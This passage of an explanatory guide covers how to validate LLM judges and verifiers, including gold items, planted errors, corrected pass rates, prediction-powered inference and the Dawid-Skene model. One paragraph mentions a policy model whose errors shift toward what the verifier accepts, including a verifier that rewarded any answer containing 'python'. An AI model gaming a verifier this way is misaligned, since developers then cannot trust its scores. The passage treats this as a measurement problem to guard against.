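A small set with an even mix of right and wrong outputs gives a developer good estimates of both of a verifier's error rates. The mix doesn't show what share of outputs are right in live use, however, and that share affects how likely a verdict is to be correct. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) gives an example from models that check the actions of medical AI agents. On an even mix, about 97% of the best judge's warnings would be correct, compared with 63% if 5% of live actions were faulty and 25% if 1% were. To estimate the share of right outputs in live use, a developer has to label a random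 sample of live outputs or correct the verifier's pass rate using its two error rates.

### Planting errors to test a verifier

Developers also have trouble finding enough natural errors. *HalluPeer* (2026) reports that two experts read 1,161 reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and found 20 hallucinations (statements with no basis in the paper). At that rate, they would need to read about 5,800 reviews to collect 100. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) adds that natural errors are unpredictable and vary between models, so a collection gathered from one model may not suit another. Many researchers therefore plant errors in correct outputs, a method known in crowdsourcing as programmatic gold.

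Ghafouri's study, one of the more careful examples, uses a simulated hospital records system in which AI agents look up test results and place orders. Ghafouri collected 193 runs that were correct according to both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter set of rules, then made 416 copies with one error each. The errors were of eight types, including the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or too low, a skipped laboratory check and a reported value that contradicts the record. Six models judged the faulty and correct versions separately. Ghafouri scored each judge by how much more often it flagged the faulty version than its correct original, so a judge that flagged everything would score zero.

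Judges who saw only the agent's final answer scored about zero, even though they flagged more than half of the correct runs. With the full record of what the agent did, the average score rose to 0.75, and individual judges caught between 71% and 96% of the planted errors while flagging between 1% and 14% of the correct runs. They scored from 0.83 to 0.93 on wrong patients, doses, units and codes, but only 0.45 on misreported values. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of all the errors, but it passed all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check. A requester who drew gold questions only from common mistakes would have missed this failure.

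Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as reordering the fields in a request, to check that the judges weren't just reacting to signs of tampering. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) builds the same check into a general tool, which tests judges on edits that should reverse a verdict and on edits that should not change it, such as a new layout or a paraphrase. Crowdsourcing requesters rarely need gold items with harmless edits, but a verifier may respond to formatting in ways that a person would not.

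Planting errors can also expose a weakness that natural errors would almost never reveal. For *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), engineers labelled every step of 300 solutions by language models. In the solutions with a correct final answer, they found 178 wrong steps, 175 of them calculation slips. The researchers then planted 60 calculation slips and 60 conceptual errors, such as a misstated rule whose numbers still came out right. The four model judges tested recognised at most about a third of the conceptual errors.

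How worrying that is depends on how often such errors occur. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of slips and 30% of conceptual errors. It would catch 60% of an even mix of the two, but 89% of errors in the proportions the engineers found. So a developer who samples evenly over error types, as CrowdFlower did, should report a catch rate for each type and weight the rates by natural frequency before quoting an overall figure. The weights can change with the difficulty of the problems, since conceptual errors were more common among wrong answers to harder ones.

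### When the answer key is wrong

Crowd workers complain about bad gold questions, but an automated verifier just scores worse on them. Mahmud started with 120 pairs of hardware designs, each with one version that passed a simulated test and one that failed it. On inspection, six of the "faulty" versions proved logically correct and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs were 5% of the set but accounted for half of the faults that the 12 models appeared to have missed. They also made the models look unable to spot one code generator's errors, and this apparent weakness mostly disappeared once Mahmud removed the six pairs.

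All 12 models had judged one of the six to be correct, and they were right. A developer can treat unanimous disagreement with the key as a reason to recheck the item, much as CrowdFlower treated complaints. But a person has to decide whether the key or the models are right. Models can all be wrong about the same item, and withdrawing items automatically would discard these cases, which are among the most valuable in the set.

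Planting errors in unchecked material creates a different fault in the answer key, which omits any defects that were already there. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted five errors in each document and counted every other reported problem as a false alarm, even if it was a genuine defect in the original. The more of these original defects a reviewer finds, the more this rule penalizes it. Verifying the originals first, as Ghafouri does, avoids most of this problem.

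Errors written by a language model need closer checking than errors made by a fixed edit. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a model that was asked to write wrong answers in Turkish under a length limit meant for one-letter verdicts, which cut many of the answers to a few words. One judge then picked the right answer only 64% of the time, compared with 96% in English. The gap persisted when Ballı increased the sample from 50 items to 500. Ballı had already worked out an explanation for it before reading the items by hand and finding the truncated text. The gap disappeared when the limit was corrected.

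Ballı made 50 items from correct sentences, replacing a number in 30 and deliberately leaving 20 unchanged. A program that compared each item with its original immediately found all 20. An advantage of fixed edits is that a program can check them this way, but the comparison proves only that the text has changed. The program would have passed the listing for the restaurant with a second branch in Denver. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 generated items from each source before calculating anything, which takes perhaps half an hour.

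### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Mahmud provides the most direct test. Each of 42 designs had two faulty versions, one with a bug that a language model had written by accident and one with a single planted change, such as a swapped operator. The 12 models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). They rejected the correct versions at nearly the same rate in both tests, 22% and 21%. A developer relying on the planted bugs would have underestimated the share of missed bugs by a factor of three. The numbers are small and come from one kind of code, but ten of the 12 models missed more real bugs than planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator is easier to spot than a model's accidental bug, which sits in code generated to look right.

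Planted errors can also stand out because they don't fit their surroundings. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people read 50 contradictions that a language model had inserted into scientific papers, and rated 34% as clashing with the neighbouring sentences but only 8% as obviously machine-written. Errors that look natural can still be unrepresentative. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), readers took 84% of a model's faulty programs for the work of students, and rated the model's programs as more plausible than real student programs. But the model's bugs were tidier and less varied, and more than two-thirds were faulty conditions or boundary errors. A verifier tested on them would encounter few of the messier errors found in real student code.

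The mismatch matters less when a developer only wants to know which of several graders is better. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) had language models damage correct texts to different degrees, then ranked automatic scoring methods by how well they tracked the damage. For question answering, the ranking was often close to one based on human judgments, with correlations above 0.9 in some set-ups. For summaries, the correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.83 depending on which model did the damage, and it varied just as much for translation. The scoring methods were mostly older formulas rather than language-model judges, so the result supports using planted errors as a first filter for choosing a verifier, and only on tasks where someone has checked the ranking against human judgments.

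Besides planting errors or waiting for them, researchers can elicit them by arranging conditions in which a model is likely to fail. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, distinguish these elicited errors from natural and synthetic ones. A developer can give a weaker model the same tasks and keep its failures, provided there is an independent way to tell which outputs are wrong. Mahmud's real bugs came from code generators in this way, with labels from simulation. *OptArgus* (2026) uses three sets to test a system that looks for errors in mathematical models: clean items, items with one planted error, and the unaltered output of several language models, where one item may contain several interrelated errors. The planted set shows which types of error the system misses, and the unaltered output shows how much those misses matter in practice.

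Even a good natural sample becomes less representative once a policy model trains on the verifier's verdicts, because the model's errors shift towards those the verifier accepts. The verifier that rewarded any answer containing "python" would have passed most planted-error tests, because nobody would have thought to plant that word. To catch such a fault, the developer has to keep sampling new gold items from the policy model's latest outputs and paying experts to label them.

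## How many known answers are needed

Each gold item that a crowd worker answers takes the place of an item whose answer the requester needs. The requester needs enough gold items to avoid misjudging the workers, but with too many it pays largely for answers it already has. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013) calculated the best balance in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*.

They studied questions with numerical answers, such as the price of a product or the winning margin in a football game. Each worker answers L items. Of these, k are gold and the rest are target items, whose true values the requester wants to find out. In the simplest version of the model,

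answer = true value + worker's bias + noise.

A worker's bias is the fixed amount by which their guesses are too high or too low. The noise varies randomly from answer to answer, and its variance (average squared size) is s² for every worker.

### The square-root rule

The simplest way to use the gold is in two stages. The requester first estimates each worker's bias from the gold items alone, then subtracts it from the worker's other answers and averages the results for each target item. The expected error follows in three steps:

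1. The estimate of a worker's bias is the average of k errors on gold items. Averaging shrinks the noise, so the estimate has variance s²/k.
2. A corrected answer to a target item contains its own noise, with variance s², plus the error in the bias estimate. Its total variance is s² + s²/k.
3. If r workers answer each target item and their errors are independent, averaging divides this by r.

The expected squared error is therefore

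(s²/r)(1 + 1/k).

More gold questions bring the second factor closer to 1 but leave fewer answers for the target items. With m workers and T target items, r is m(L − k)/T, so the error is proportional to (1 + 1/k)/(L − k). The error is smallest when k is √(L + 1) − 1, or roughly the square root of L. A worker who answers 100 items should get about 9 gold ones.

| Gold items out of 100 | Squared error compared with the best choice |
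|---|---|
| 1 | 65% higher |
| 5 | 3% higher |
| 9 | lowest |
| 20 | 7% higher |
| 50 | 67% higher |

A requester doesn't need to use exactly this number. Hettiachchi and colleagues quote the square root as a rule of thumb, and using about twice as many gold items, 20 out of 100, raises the squared error by only 7%. The formula also doesn't account for what workers learn from feedback on gold items.

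Gold items use up some of each worker's answers and still leave the estimate of the worker's bias imprecise. If 9 of each worker's 100 items are gold, the results are about as accurate as if each worker's bias were known and each had answered 82 target items. Of the 18-answer difference, nine answers went to gold items, and the remaining uncertainty about bias reduces accuracy as much as losing another nine would.

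Liu and colleagues found that, for large numbers of answers, the best number of gold items, k, is close to √(2L) if workers differ only in noise and √(3L) if they differ in both bias and noise. Their more exact formulas give 12 and 15 gold items out of 100, respectively.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that the analysis gives every worker the same number of items, whereas on real platforms a few people do most of the work. Liu and colleagues replied that the results should extend to unequal workloads. If the rule applies to each worker separately, a worker who answers 16 items needs 3 gold ones, or 19% of their work, and one who answers 1,600 needs 39, or 2%. A fixed percentage would therefore give occasional workers too few gold items and regular workers too many. Liu and colleagues also said they had found the same square-root growth in a standard model of multiple-choice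 answers, multiplied by a constant that depends on the workers.

### Using the other answers too

A requester can also learn about a worker's bias from items without known answers. If Ana's prices are on average $5 below Ben's on the products they both priced, her bias is probably about $5 lower than his. Liu and colleagues' joint estimator uses all such comparisons, together with the gold, to estimate the biases and the true values at the same time. (The Dawid–Skene model does something similar for answers that are categories.)

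Comparing workers can't reveal whether the whole crowd guesses too low. If every true price were $5 higher and every worker's bias $5 lower, the answers would look exactly the same. Gold is needed mainly to settle this one common shift, and every worker's gold answers contribute to it. With as many workers as target items, and items assigned at random, the best number of gold items per worker is about

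L/√T.

For 100 answers per worker and 400 target items, this gives 5 gold items, compared with 9 for the two-stage method, and the squared error is about 9% lower. As the number of target items grows, the best number of gold items falls to one.

The saving depends on the model being right. Liu and colleagues simulated workers who differed in both bias and noise, then analysed their answers with a model that assumed nobody was biased. The two-stage method still did best with about the predicted number of gold items. The joint method did best when almost half of each worker's items were gold, and even then its error was clearly larger than the two-stage method's. A likely reason is that the simulated workers guessed too high on average. The joint method scores workers partly by how close they are to the others, so sharing the crowd's mistake raises a worker's score, whereas the two-stage method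 scores them only against known answers.

Liu and colleagues also tested the rules on two real datasets. In one, 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items. In the other, 386 people predicted the point difference in 245 American football games, with professional bookmakers' point spreads serving as the true values. The predicted numbers of gold items were close to the best numbers for football. They were too low for prices, but this reduced accuracy only slightly.

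The students all tended to underestimate prices, so correcting for bias helped more than giving noisy students less weight. The football forecasters had no common bias, but some were noisier than others, so weighting worked better. A model that allowed for both bias and noise did best when each worker answered many items, but it could overfit when they answered few. Liu and colleagues recommend very little gold when the requester trusts the model, and the two-stage method when the requester doubts it. A requester with a new task usually has doubts and needs some gold to find out which kind of mistake the workers make.

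### Why the calculation changes for a verifier

For a verifier that grades a million outputs, the square-root rule would give about 1,000 gold items. But the reasoning behind the rule doesn't apply here, because verdicts cost so little that grading gold items displaces almost no other work. The developer runs short of expert labels instead, and the rule doesn't include their cost.

Averaging also helps less. In a crowd, the errors in the bias estimates differ from worker to worker and partly cancel. A single verifier has one set of biases, which affects every output it grades. Another of the NeurIPS reviewers asked about a crowd whose members all share one bias, and the authors replied that such a crowd still needs at least one gold item. In that case, if the developer wants the average score of N outputs and has k gold items, the squared error is

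s²/N + s²/k.

Grading more outputs shrinks the first term towards zero and leaves the second unchanged. With a million outputs and 100 gold items, nearly all the error comes from the gold items.

Adding verifiers doesn't remove the shortage of labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) treats panel design as a problem of accounting for limited labels. Another judge may add information, but the developer needs labels to learn how to combine that judge with the others and to check that the larger panel is better.

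### The margin on a corrected pass rate

When verdicts are pass or fail, the formula for correcting a verifier's pass rate follows from counting where the passes come from. If a share θ of the outputs is right, the verifier passes

pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

The first term is the right outputs it passes, and the second is the wrong ones it passes by mistake. Solving for θ gives

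θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a verifier with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity passes 60% of a model's outputs. The corrected pass rate is 0.4/0.7, or 57%. This figure is uncertain partly because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. With 100 right and 100 wrong outputs in the trusted set, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is 3 points for the sensitivity and 4 points for the specificity. An error of that size in either one shifts the corrected pass rate by about 2.4 points. Combined, they give a standard error of about 3.5 points and a 95% margin of about 7 points.

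*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a general formula that adds the uncertainty from the graded outputs to the uncertainty from the two error rates. For this verifier, the formula gives the following margins, in percentage points.

| Outputs graded | 25 right and 25 wrong gold items | 100 of each | 400 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±14.3 | ±8.1 | ±5.5 |
| 10,000 | ±13.6 | ±6.9 | ±3.7 |
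| 1,000,000 | ±13.6 | ±6.8 | ±3.4 |

With 100 gold items of each kind, increasing the number of outputs from 10,000 to a million reduces the margin of error by a tenth of a percentage point. Halving the margin requires four times as many gold items.

An even split between right and wrong gold items is best in this example, but not always. If the verifier passed 80% of the outputs, most of them would be right, and its sensitivity would matter more. The paper's rule would then put about 150 of the 200 labels on right outputs, which would reduce the margin from 7.4 points to 6.3. However, the developer has to find those outputs first, and learns whether an output is right only after an expert has labelled it. The paper suggests starting with a pilot of about ten right and ten wrong outputs.

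Weak verifiers have much wider margins because the formula's denominator, Youden's J, is small. For the same model and the same 200 gold items, a verifier with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity would have a margin of about 20 points.

The correction can also be a poor use of expert time. Without the verifier, expert labels on 200 of the model's outputs chosen at random would have given a margin of 6.9 points, practically the same as with it. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a verifier that is equally good on right and wrong outputs has to be more than about 85% accurate before the correction can give a smaller margin than the experts alone. None of the seven models it tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, though Claude Opus 4.6 was fairly close. People's tastes differ, so no judge could match all the votes.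 On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

### Borrowed error rates

The corrected pass rate still has one practical advantage because a developer can measure the error rates once and reuse them for many models, as long as the rates stay the same from model to model.

Fiedler (2026) tested the shortcut in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Measured against those answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But the verifier, Mistral Large, was much better at grading Qwen's answers (J = 0.38) than Gemma's (J = 0.09).

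| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the wrong answer worse, and its interval still excluded zero. With separate error rates, the interval no longer excluded zero, but it was too wide to be useful. Only prediction-powered inference, a related method, put the right model ahead, but it overstated the lead, possibly because of an unlucky draw of labelled questions. A second verifier, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same pattern.

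A developer can sometimes anticipate this problem. In biology, J differed between the two models by more than chance would likely explain. In mathematics, the difference was small enough that it could be chance, yet the shared correction still put Qwen clearly ahead when the two models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats a large difference in J as a warning, but does not consider a small one enough to justify sharing error rates.

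*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) had a similar problem when it used two model judges to estimate how many labels were wrong in ImageNet-Hard, an image recognition benchmark. With the judges' error rates borrowed from other sets of images, the corrected estimate for the whole benchmark ranged from 37% to 58%. With error rates measured against human labels, it was 40%, close to the 36% that the human labels gave directly.

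### Adding a measured correction

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. It makes no assumptions about how the machine works or what mistakes it makes. For a verifier, the developer takes the average verdict on a large number of outputs, then has experts label a random sample of the same model's outputs and measures how far the verifier is off on that sample:

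estimate = average verdict on the many outputs + average of (expert label − verdict) on the labelled ones.

Suppose the verifier passes 60% of all outputs. On a random sample of 200, it passes 120 and the experts pass 114. The verifier's pass rate on the sample is 3 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all outputs is 57%. The developer doesn't need to know the verifier's sensitivity or specificity, since the sample shows their combined effect on this model directly.

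The correction is itself uncertain. If the verifier is nearly unrelated to the truth, the differences between labels and verdicts can vary more than the labels do, and the estimate is then worse than one based on the experts' labels alone. A later refinement multiplies the verdicts by a weight in both parts of the formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any fixed weight keeps the estimate unbiased, because whatever the weighted verdicts add to the first part is, on average, subtracted in the second. A weight of zero removes the verdicts from the estimate. The best weight depends on how closely the verdicts follow the labels, so a useless verifier gets a weight near zero.

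For the verifier with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the best weight is about 0.71. With 200 labels and unlimited graded outputs, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Experts label 200 random outputs, no verifier | ±6.9 points |
| Corrected pass rate, 100 right and 100 wrong gold items | ±6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | ±5.2 points |
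| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±4.8 points |

Prediction-powered inference does better here because it also uses the share of labelled outputs that are right. The corrected pass rate ignores that share because the share would be misleading if the developer had deliberately collected equal numbers of right and wrong outputs.

That is also why a developer can't use a balanced or planted gold set for prediction-powered inference in this form. Suppose the same verifier checks a model that is right half the time. If only a quarter of the labelled outputs were right, the verifier would seem to overstate the model's accuracy by 12.5 points instead of 5, and the estimate would be 42.5% instead of 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* found such errors in prediction-powered inference in a simulation where the labelled and live sets had different shares of right outputs,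 while the corrected pass rate stayed accurate. The corrected pass rate therefore suits a curated gold set, provided the verifier's error rates carry over to the live outputs, and prediction-powered inference suits labels on a fresh random sample of the model's outputs.

### Why a weaker verifier can at most halve the labels

Prediction-powered inference saves the most expert labels when the verifier is much more reliable than the model it grades. But developers often want to evaluate a new model that may be better than any verifier they have. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that in this case a verifier can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half, however many outputs it grades.

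Their proof has two parts. They first show that no unbiased method can beat prediction-powered inference with the best weight when labels and verdicts are both pass or fail. With unlimited verdicts, each expert label is then worth

1/(1 − ρ²)

labels without the verifier, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and expert labels. The second part shows that ρ² can't exceed one half if the verifier agrees with the experts no more often than the model is right, and at least half the time. The multiplier is then at most 2.

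To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model is right on 98% of its outputs, and a verifier has 98% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Out of 10,000 outputs, 200 are wrong, and the verifier correctly fails 196 of them. It also fails 2% of the 9,800 right outputs, which is another 196, so half of its fails are mistakes. By grading millions of outputs, the developer can measure very precisely that the verifier fails 3.9% of them, but only expert labels can show how many of those fails are deserved. In a random sample, fewer than 4 labels in 100 fall on a failed output. With the verifier, each label is as informative as 1.92 labels without it.

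The best possible verifier with the same number of mistakes would make all of them by failing right outputs. It would fail 400 outputs, of which 200 were wrong and 200 right, and each label would be worth 1.96 labels used without a verifier. For this case, Dorner and colleagues reach the limit of 2 by letting the accuracy of both the model and the verifier approach 100%.

The same verifier with 98% sensitivity and specificity is far more useful on a weaker model. If the model were right only 57% of the time, 200 labels with the verifier would be as useful as about 2,500 without it, a multiplier of 12.5. Dorner and colleagues extend their limit to such cases, showing that if the verifier makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the multiplier can't exceed 2/ε. A verifier that makes half as many mistakes could therefore reduce the labels needed to a quarter at best, though the actual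 saving may be much smaller.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a verifier reduces the number of expert labels needed. If a model is right 98% of the time, a program that passes every output agrees with the experts on 98% of them but saves no labels. Uncorrected verdicts can also reverse a ranking of models. Suppose a weaker model's answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and the better models get right everything it gets right. Each additional question that a better model answers correctly then counts as a mistake, so the best model gets the lowest score.

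In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the multiplier was usually below 2, and often well below it, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model it was judging. With pass-or-fail verdicts on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models tested are now old, and both judges and the models they judge have since become more accurate, but the limit depends on how the two compare.

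The savings could be larger because several assumptions may not hold. Comparing the model's accuracy with the verifier's makes most sense if checking an answer is about as hard as producing one. But running tests on a program can be much easier than writing it, so a verifier may make far fewer mistakes than even the best model.

The limit also assumes that experts label a random sample. A developer could instead send them more of the outputs that the verifier failed, since those are the uncertain ones. For the 98% model, splitting 200 labels equally between passed and failed outputs would, on paper, make each label worth almost 13 randomly sampled labels used without the verifier. But that figure assumes that only about 4 in every 10,000 passed outputs are wrong, and a hundred labels can't confirm such a low rate. Even if the experts found no mistakes among 100 passed outputs, the true rate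 could plausibly be as high as 3%.

Dorner and colleagues point out that their argument also applies to crowd workers. If a crowd's majority vote is less accurate than the model being evaluated, the crowd's labels are much less useful than experts' labels. Requesters could mostly ignore this limit when they paid people to label photographs, because people were better at the task than the software trained on their labels.

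### Planning and reporting with honest margins

A developer can use these formulas to choose the number of labels in advance. To estimate a 57% pass rate to within 3 points, experts without a verifier would need to label about 1,050 random outputs. With the verifier that has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, they would need to label about 520.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes a study design in which the judge scores every item and people score a subsample. The size of the subsample depends on the difference the study needs to detect and the desired chance of detecting it. Kim also assigns more human ratings to the kinds of items on which the judge's scores predict human ratings poorly.

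*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a simpler minimum of 30 human labels for each condition and measure. That may be enough to run the statistics, but the results will be too imprecise to show much. With 30 labels, the margin of error on a 57% pass rate is about 18 points without a verifier and 12 or 13 points with one that doubles the value of each label. The paper also recommends dropping a judge, or improving it and testing it again on separate data, if its squared correlation with the human labels is below 0.2. At 0.2, each human label is worth 1.25 labels used without the judge, so the judge saves at most a fifth of the labels.

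Its other two conditions are easy to break by accident. The developer has to choose the labelled items at random, so they can't label only suspicious-looking outputs and treat them as typical. The developer also has to tune the judge on items other than these, or the correction will be too small.

Fiedler's checklist for published results covers what readers need to judge a margin. A report should state whether and how it corrected the verdicts, how many labels it used, and whether it collected them separately for each model. It should also give the verifier's sensitivity and specificity, with margins for both, and explain which sources of chance the final interval includes. An interval based only on the number of graded outputs leaves out the largest of these sources. For the verifier in the earlier example, a million verdicts would give a margin of 0.1 points around 60%, even though the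 true figure is 57%.

Correctly calculated margins of error can be too wide to separate models of similar quality. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* used a tenth of the human votes on Chatbot Arena to correct GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts. The intervals for six models contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

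## Estimating error rates from disagreement with the Dawid–Skene model

Every method so far measures graders against answers from a trusted source, but sometimes no such answers exist. When several doctors take the same patient's history, they may record different answers to the same question, and there is often no way to look up the right one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates from the pattern of their disagreements. Ipeirotis used this method to identify the worker who marked almost every website G.

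*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) reanalyses the data from the 1979 paper. Five anaesthetists read forms about 45 patients and rated each patient's preoperative health on a four-point scale. One of them rated all the forms three times, several weeks apart.

How often graders agree doesn't measure how accurate they are. Two graders who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree every time, as Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014). Agreement rates also don't show which of two disagreeing graders is better.

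### What the model assumes

The Dawid–Skene model gives each item one true class, which nobody observes. It has two sets of unknown quantities:

- the class shares, where πₖ is the share of items whose true class is k
- a confusion matrix for each grader, where θⱼₖ(a) is the probability that grader j answers a when the true class is k.

Like the log-odds weights, it also assumes that the graders' mistakes are independent once the true class is fixed. The probability of the answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on to one item is then

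Σₖ πₖ × θ₁ₖ(a₁) × θ₂ₖ(a₂) × θ₃ₖ(a₃) × …

Each term is the probability that the item belongs to class k and that the graders answer as they did. Multiplying these sums across all items gives the likelihood, the probability of the whole table of answers. The method looks for the class shares and confusion matrices that maximize the likelihood.

The matrices can show which direction each grader errs in. Pullin and colleagues fitted the model to the judgments of five dentists who looked for decay on X-rays, with no other information about the teeth. By the model's estimate, one dentist caught 91% of the decayed teeth but also called 31% of the healthy ones decayed. The other four caught between 41% and 71% of the decayed teeth and called at most 10% of the healthy ones decayed.

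### One item by hand

Suppose for the moment that the error rates are known. Grader A is right 90% of the time about whether a photograph shows a shoe, and graders B and C are each right 60% of the time. Half of the photographs show a shoe. For one photograph, A says yes, and B and C say no.

If the photograph shows a shoe, A is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it doesn't, A is wrong and the others are right, with probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of a shoe is therefore

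0.144 ÷ (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8,

although the majority said no. Adding up log-odds weights would give the same answer.

The class shares can also lower the probability of the majority's answer. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two of three annotators choose category 1, but the third is more reliable and only 20% of items belong to category 1. The model gives category 1 a probability of 11%. The probability would be 34% if the two categories were equally common.

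### One round of the loop

In practice the error rates are unknown. If the requester had the true answers, the error rates would follow from counting, and if the requester had the error rates, the true answers would follow from the calculation above. The method starts with a guess about the answers and alternates between the two:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as its provisional answer.
2. Count how often each grader gives each answer for each provisional class, which gives the confusion matrices, and count the classes, which gives their shares.
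3. Use these to work out the probability of each class for every item.
4. Go back to step 2 with the probabilities in place of the majority votes, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this expectation–maximisation, or EM. On the second pass, a photograph with a 31% chance of showing a shoe counts as 0.31 of a shoe and 0.69 of a non-shoe.

The table below shows the votes of A, B and C on 100 photographs. The counts are what we would expect if the graders were right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, but the method doesn't take these accuracies as input.

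| Who said yes | Photographs | Chance of a shoe after one round | Chance of a shoe at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 17 | 98% | 95% |
| A and one other | 24 | 82% | 90% |
| Only A | 9 | 31% | 80% |
| Only B and C | 9 | 69% | 20% |
| Only B or only C | 24 | 18% | 10% |
| Nobody | 17 | 2% | 5% |

The majority vote is yes for the first two groups and for the nine photographs that only B and C accepted, 50 photographs in all. A said yes to 41 of these, so A's estimated sensitivity is 82%. B and C each said yes to 38, or 76%. The counts for the other 50 photographs mirror these, so each estimated specificity equals the corresponding sensitivity.

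For a photograph that only A accepted, the calculation is now 0.82 × 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.047 for a shoe and 0.18 × 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.104 against, so the chance of a shoe is 31%. The majority's answer is still more likely to be right, but A's lone yes now affects the estimate.

That completes one round. Repeating the count with these probabilities lowers A's estimated accuracy to 78% and that of B and C to 70%. The majority vote had overrated B and C, because each of them had voted in it, and underrated A, because the other two could outvote A. In the sixth round, the estimated chance that A's lone yes is right passes 50%. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", and the accuracy estimates take hundreds more rounds to approach 90%, 60% and 60%. By then, the chance that A's lone yes is right is approaching 80%.

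The likelihood never falls from one round of the expectation–maximization loop to the next, but Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) note in *Learning From Crowds* that the loop may stop at a local maximum, a solution better than those near it but not the best overall, so they suggest running it from several starting points.

### What disagreement cannot settle

Suppose A is right only 10% of the time and B and C only 40%, and that every answer in the last column of the table is reversed. A photograph that only A accepted then has a 20% chance of showing a shoe. This reversed solution predicts the same votes as the original, so no number of photographs could show which is correct. With four classes, all 24 ways to rename the classes fit the votes equally well.

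Choosing between them requires assuming that graders are mostly better than chance. One way to do this is to start from majority votes. Pullin and colleagues build the assumption into the model as a weak prior, roughly as if each grader had already judged eight items of each class and got 60% of them right. The data can still outweigh this prior for a grader who answers backwards. But Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many graders give wrong answers on purpose, the model can't be used to identify the correct ones. They saw no sign of this in their own data.

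A panel of language models could be worse than chance on a difficult set of items, even with no motive to lie. If the wrong answers are more fluent than the right ones, most of the judges may prefer the wrong ones. The Dawid–Skene model would then estimate low error rates for those judges and label the fluent answers correct.

Some uses don't depend on the orientation. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits the model to verdicts from language-model judges and, without gold labels, picks the orientation that agrees better with the majority votes. It then measures how uncertain each verdict is, which is the same under either orientation because an 80% chance of yes is as uncertain as a 20% chance.

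With only two graders, the votes leave much more than the orientation undetermined. Two yes-or-no graders produce four combinations of votes. The shares of these combinations add up to 100%, so the data supply only three independent numbers, while the model has five unknowns (the class share and two error rates for each grader). A third grader raises both counts to seven. The votes then determine the error rates, apart from the orientation, if every grader is at least somewhat informative and their mistakes are independent. Language models may well share mistakes, and *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) warns that the method can't recover their error rates if they do.

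Even then, error rates estimated from three graders can be very imprecise. In the shoe example, if A were right every time and B and C were right 58% of the time, the expected votes would be almost the same as before. On 100 photographs, the likelihoods of the two explanations differ by about 1%, and even 10,000 photographs would favour the true one by only about 3 to 1. The two explanations still lead to different decisions, because if A is always right, A's vote alone should decide the label of every photograph.

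Small chance variations in the votes can therefore push the best estimate to 100%. Pullin and colleagues report that EM often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in the 1979 paper. They prefer to average over many plausible sets of error rates. For one of the anaesthetists' patients, averaging gave a 62% chance of the second health class and 38% of the first, while the single best-fitting set gave 98% and 2%.

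### Holding the gold answers fixed

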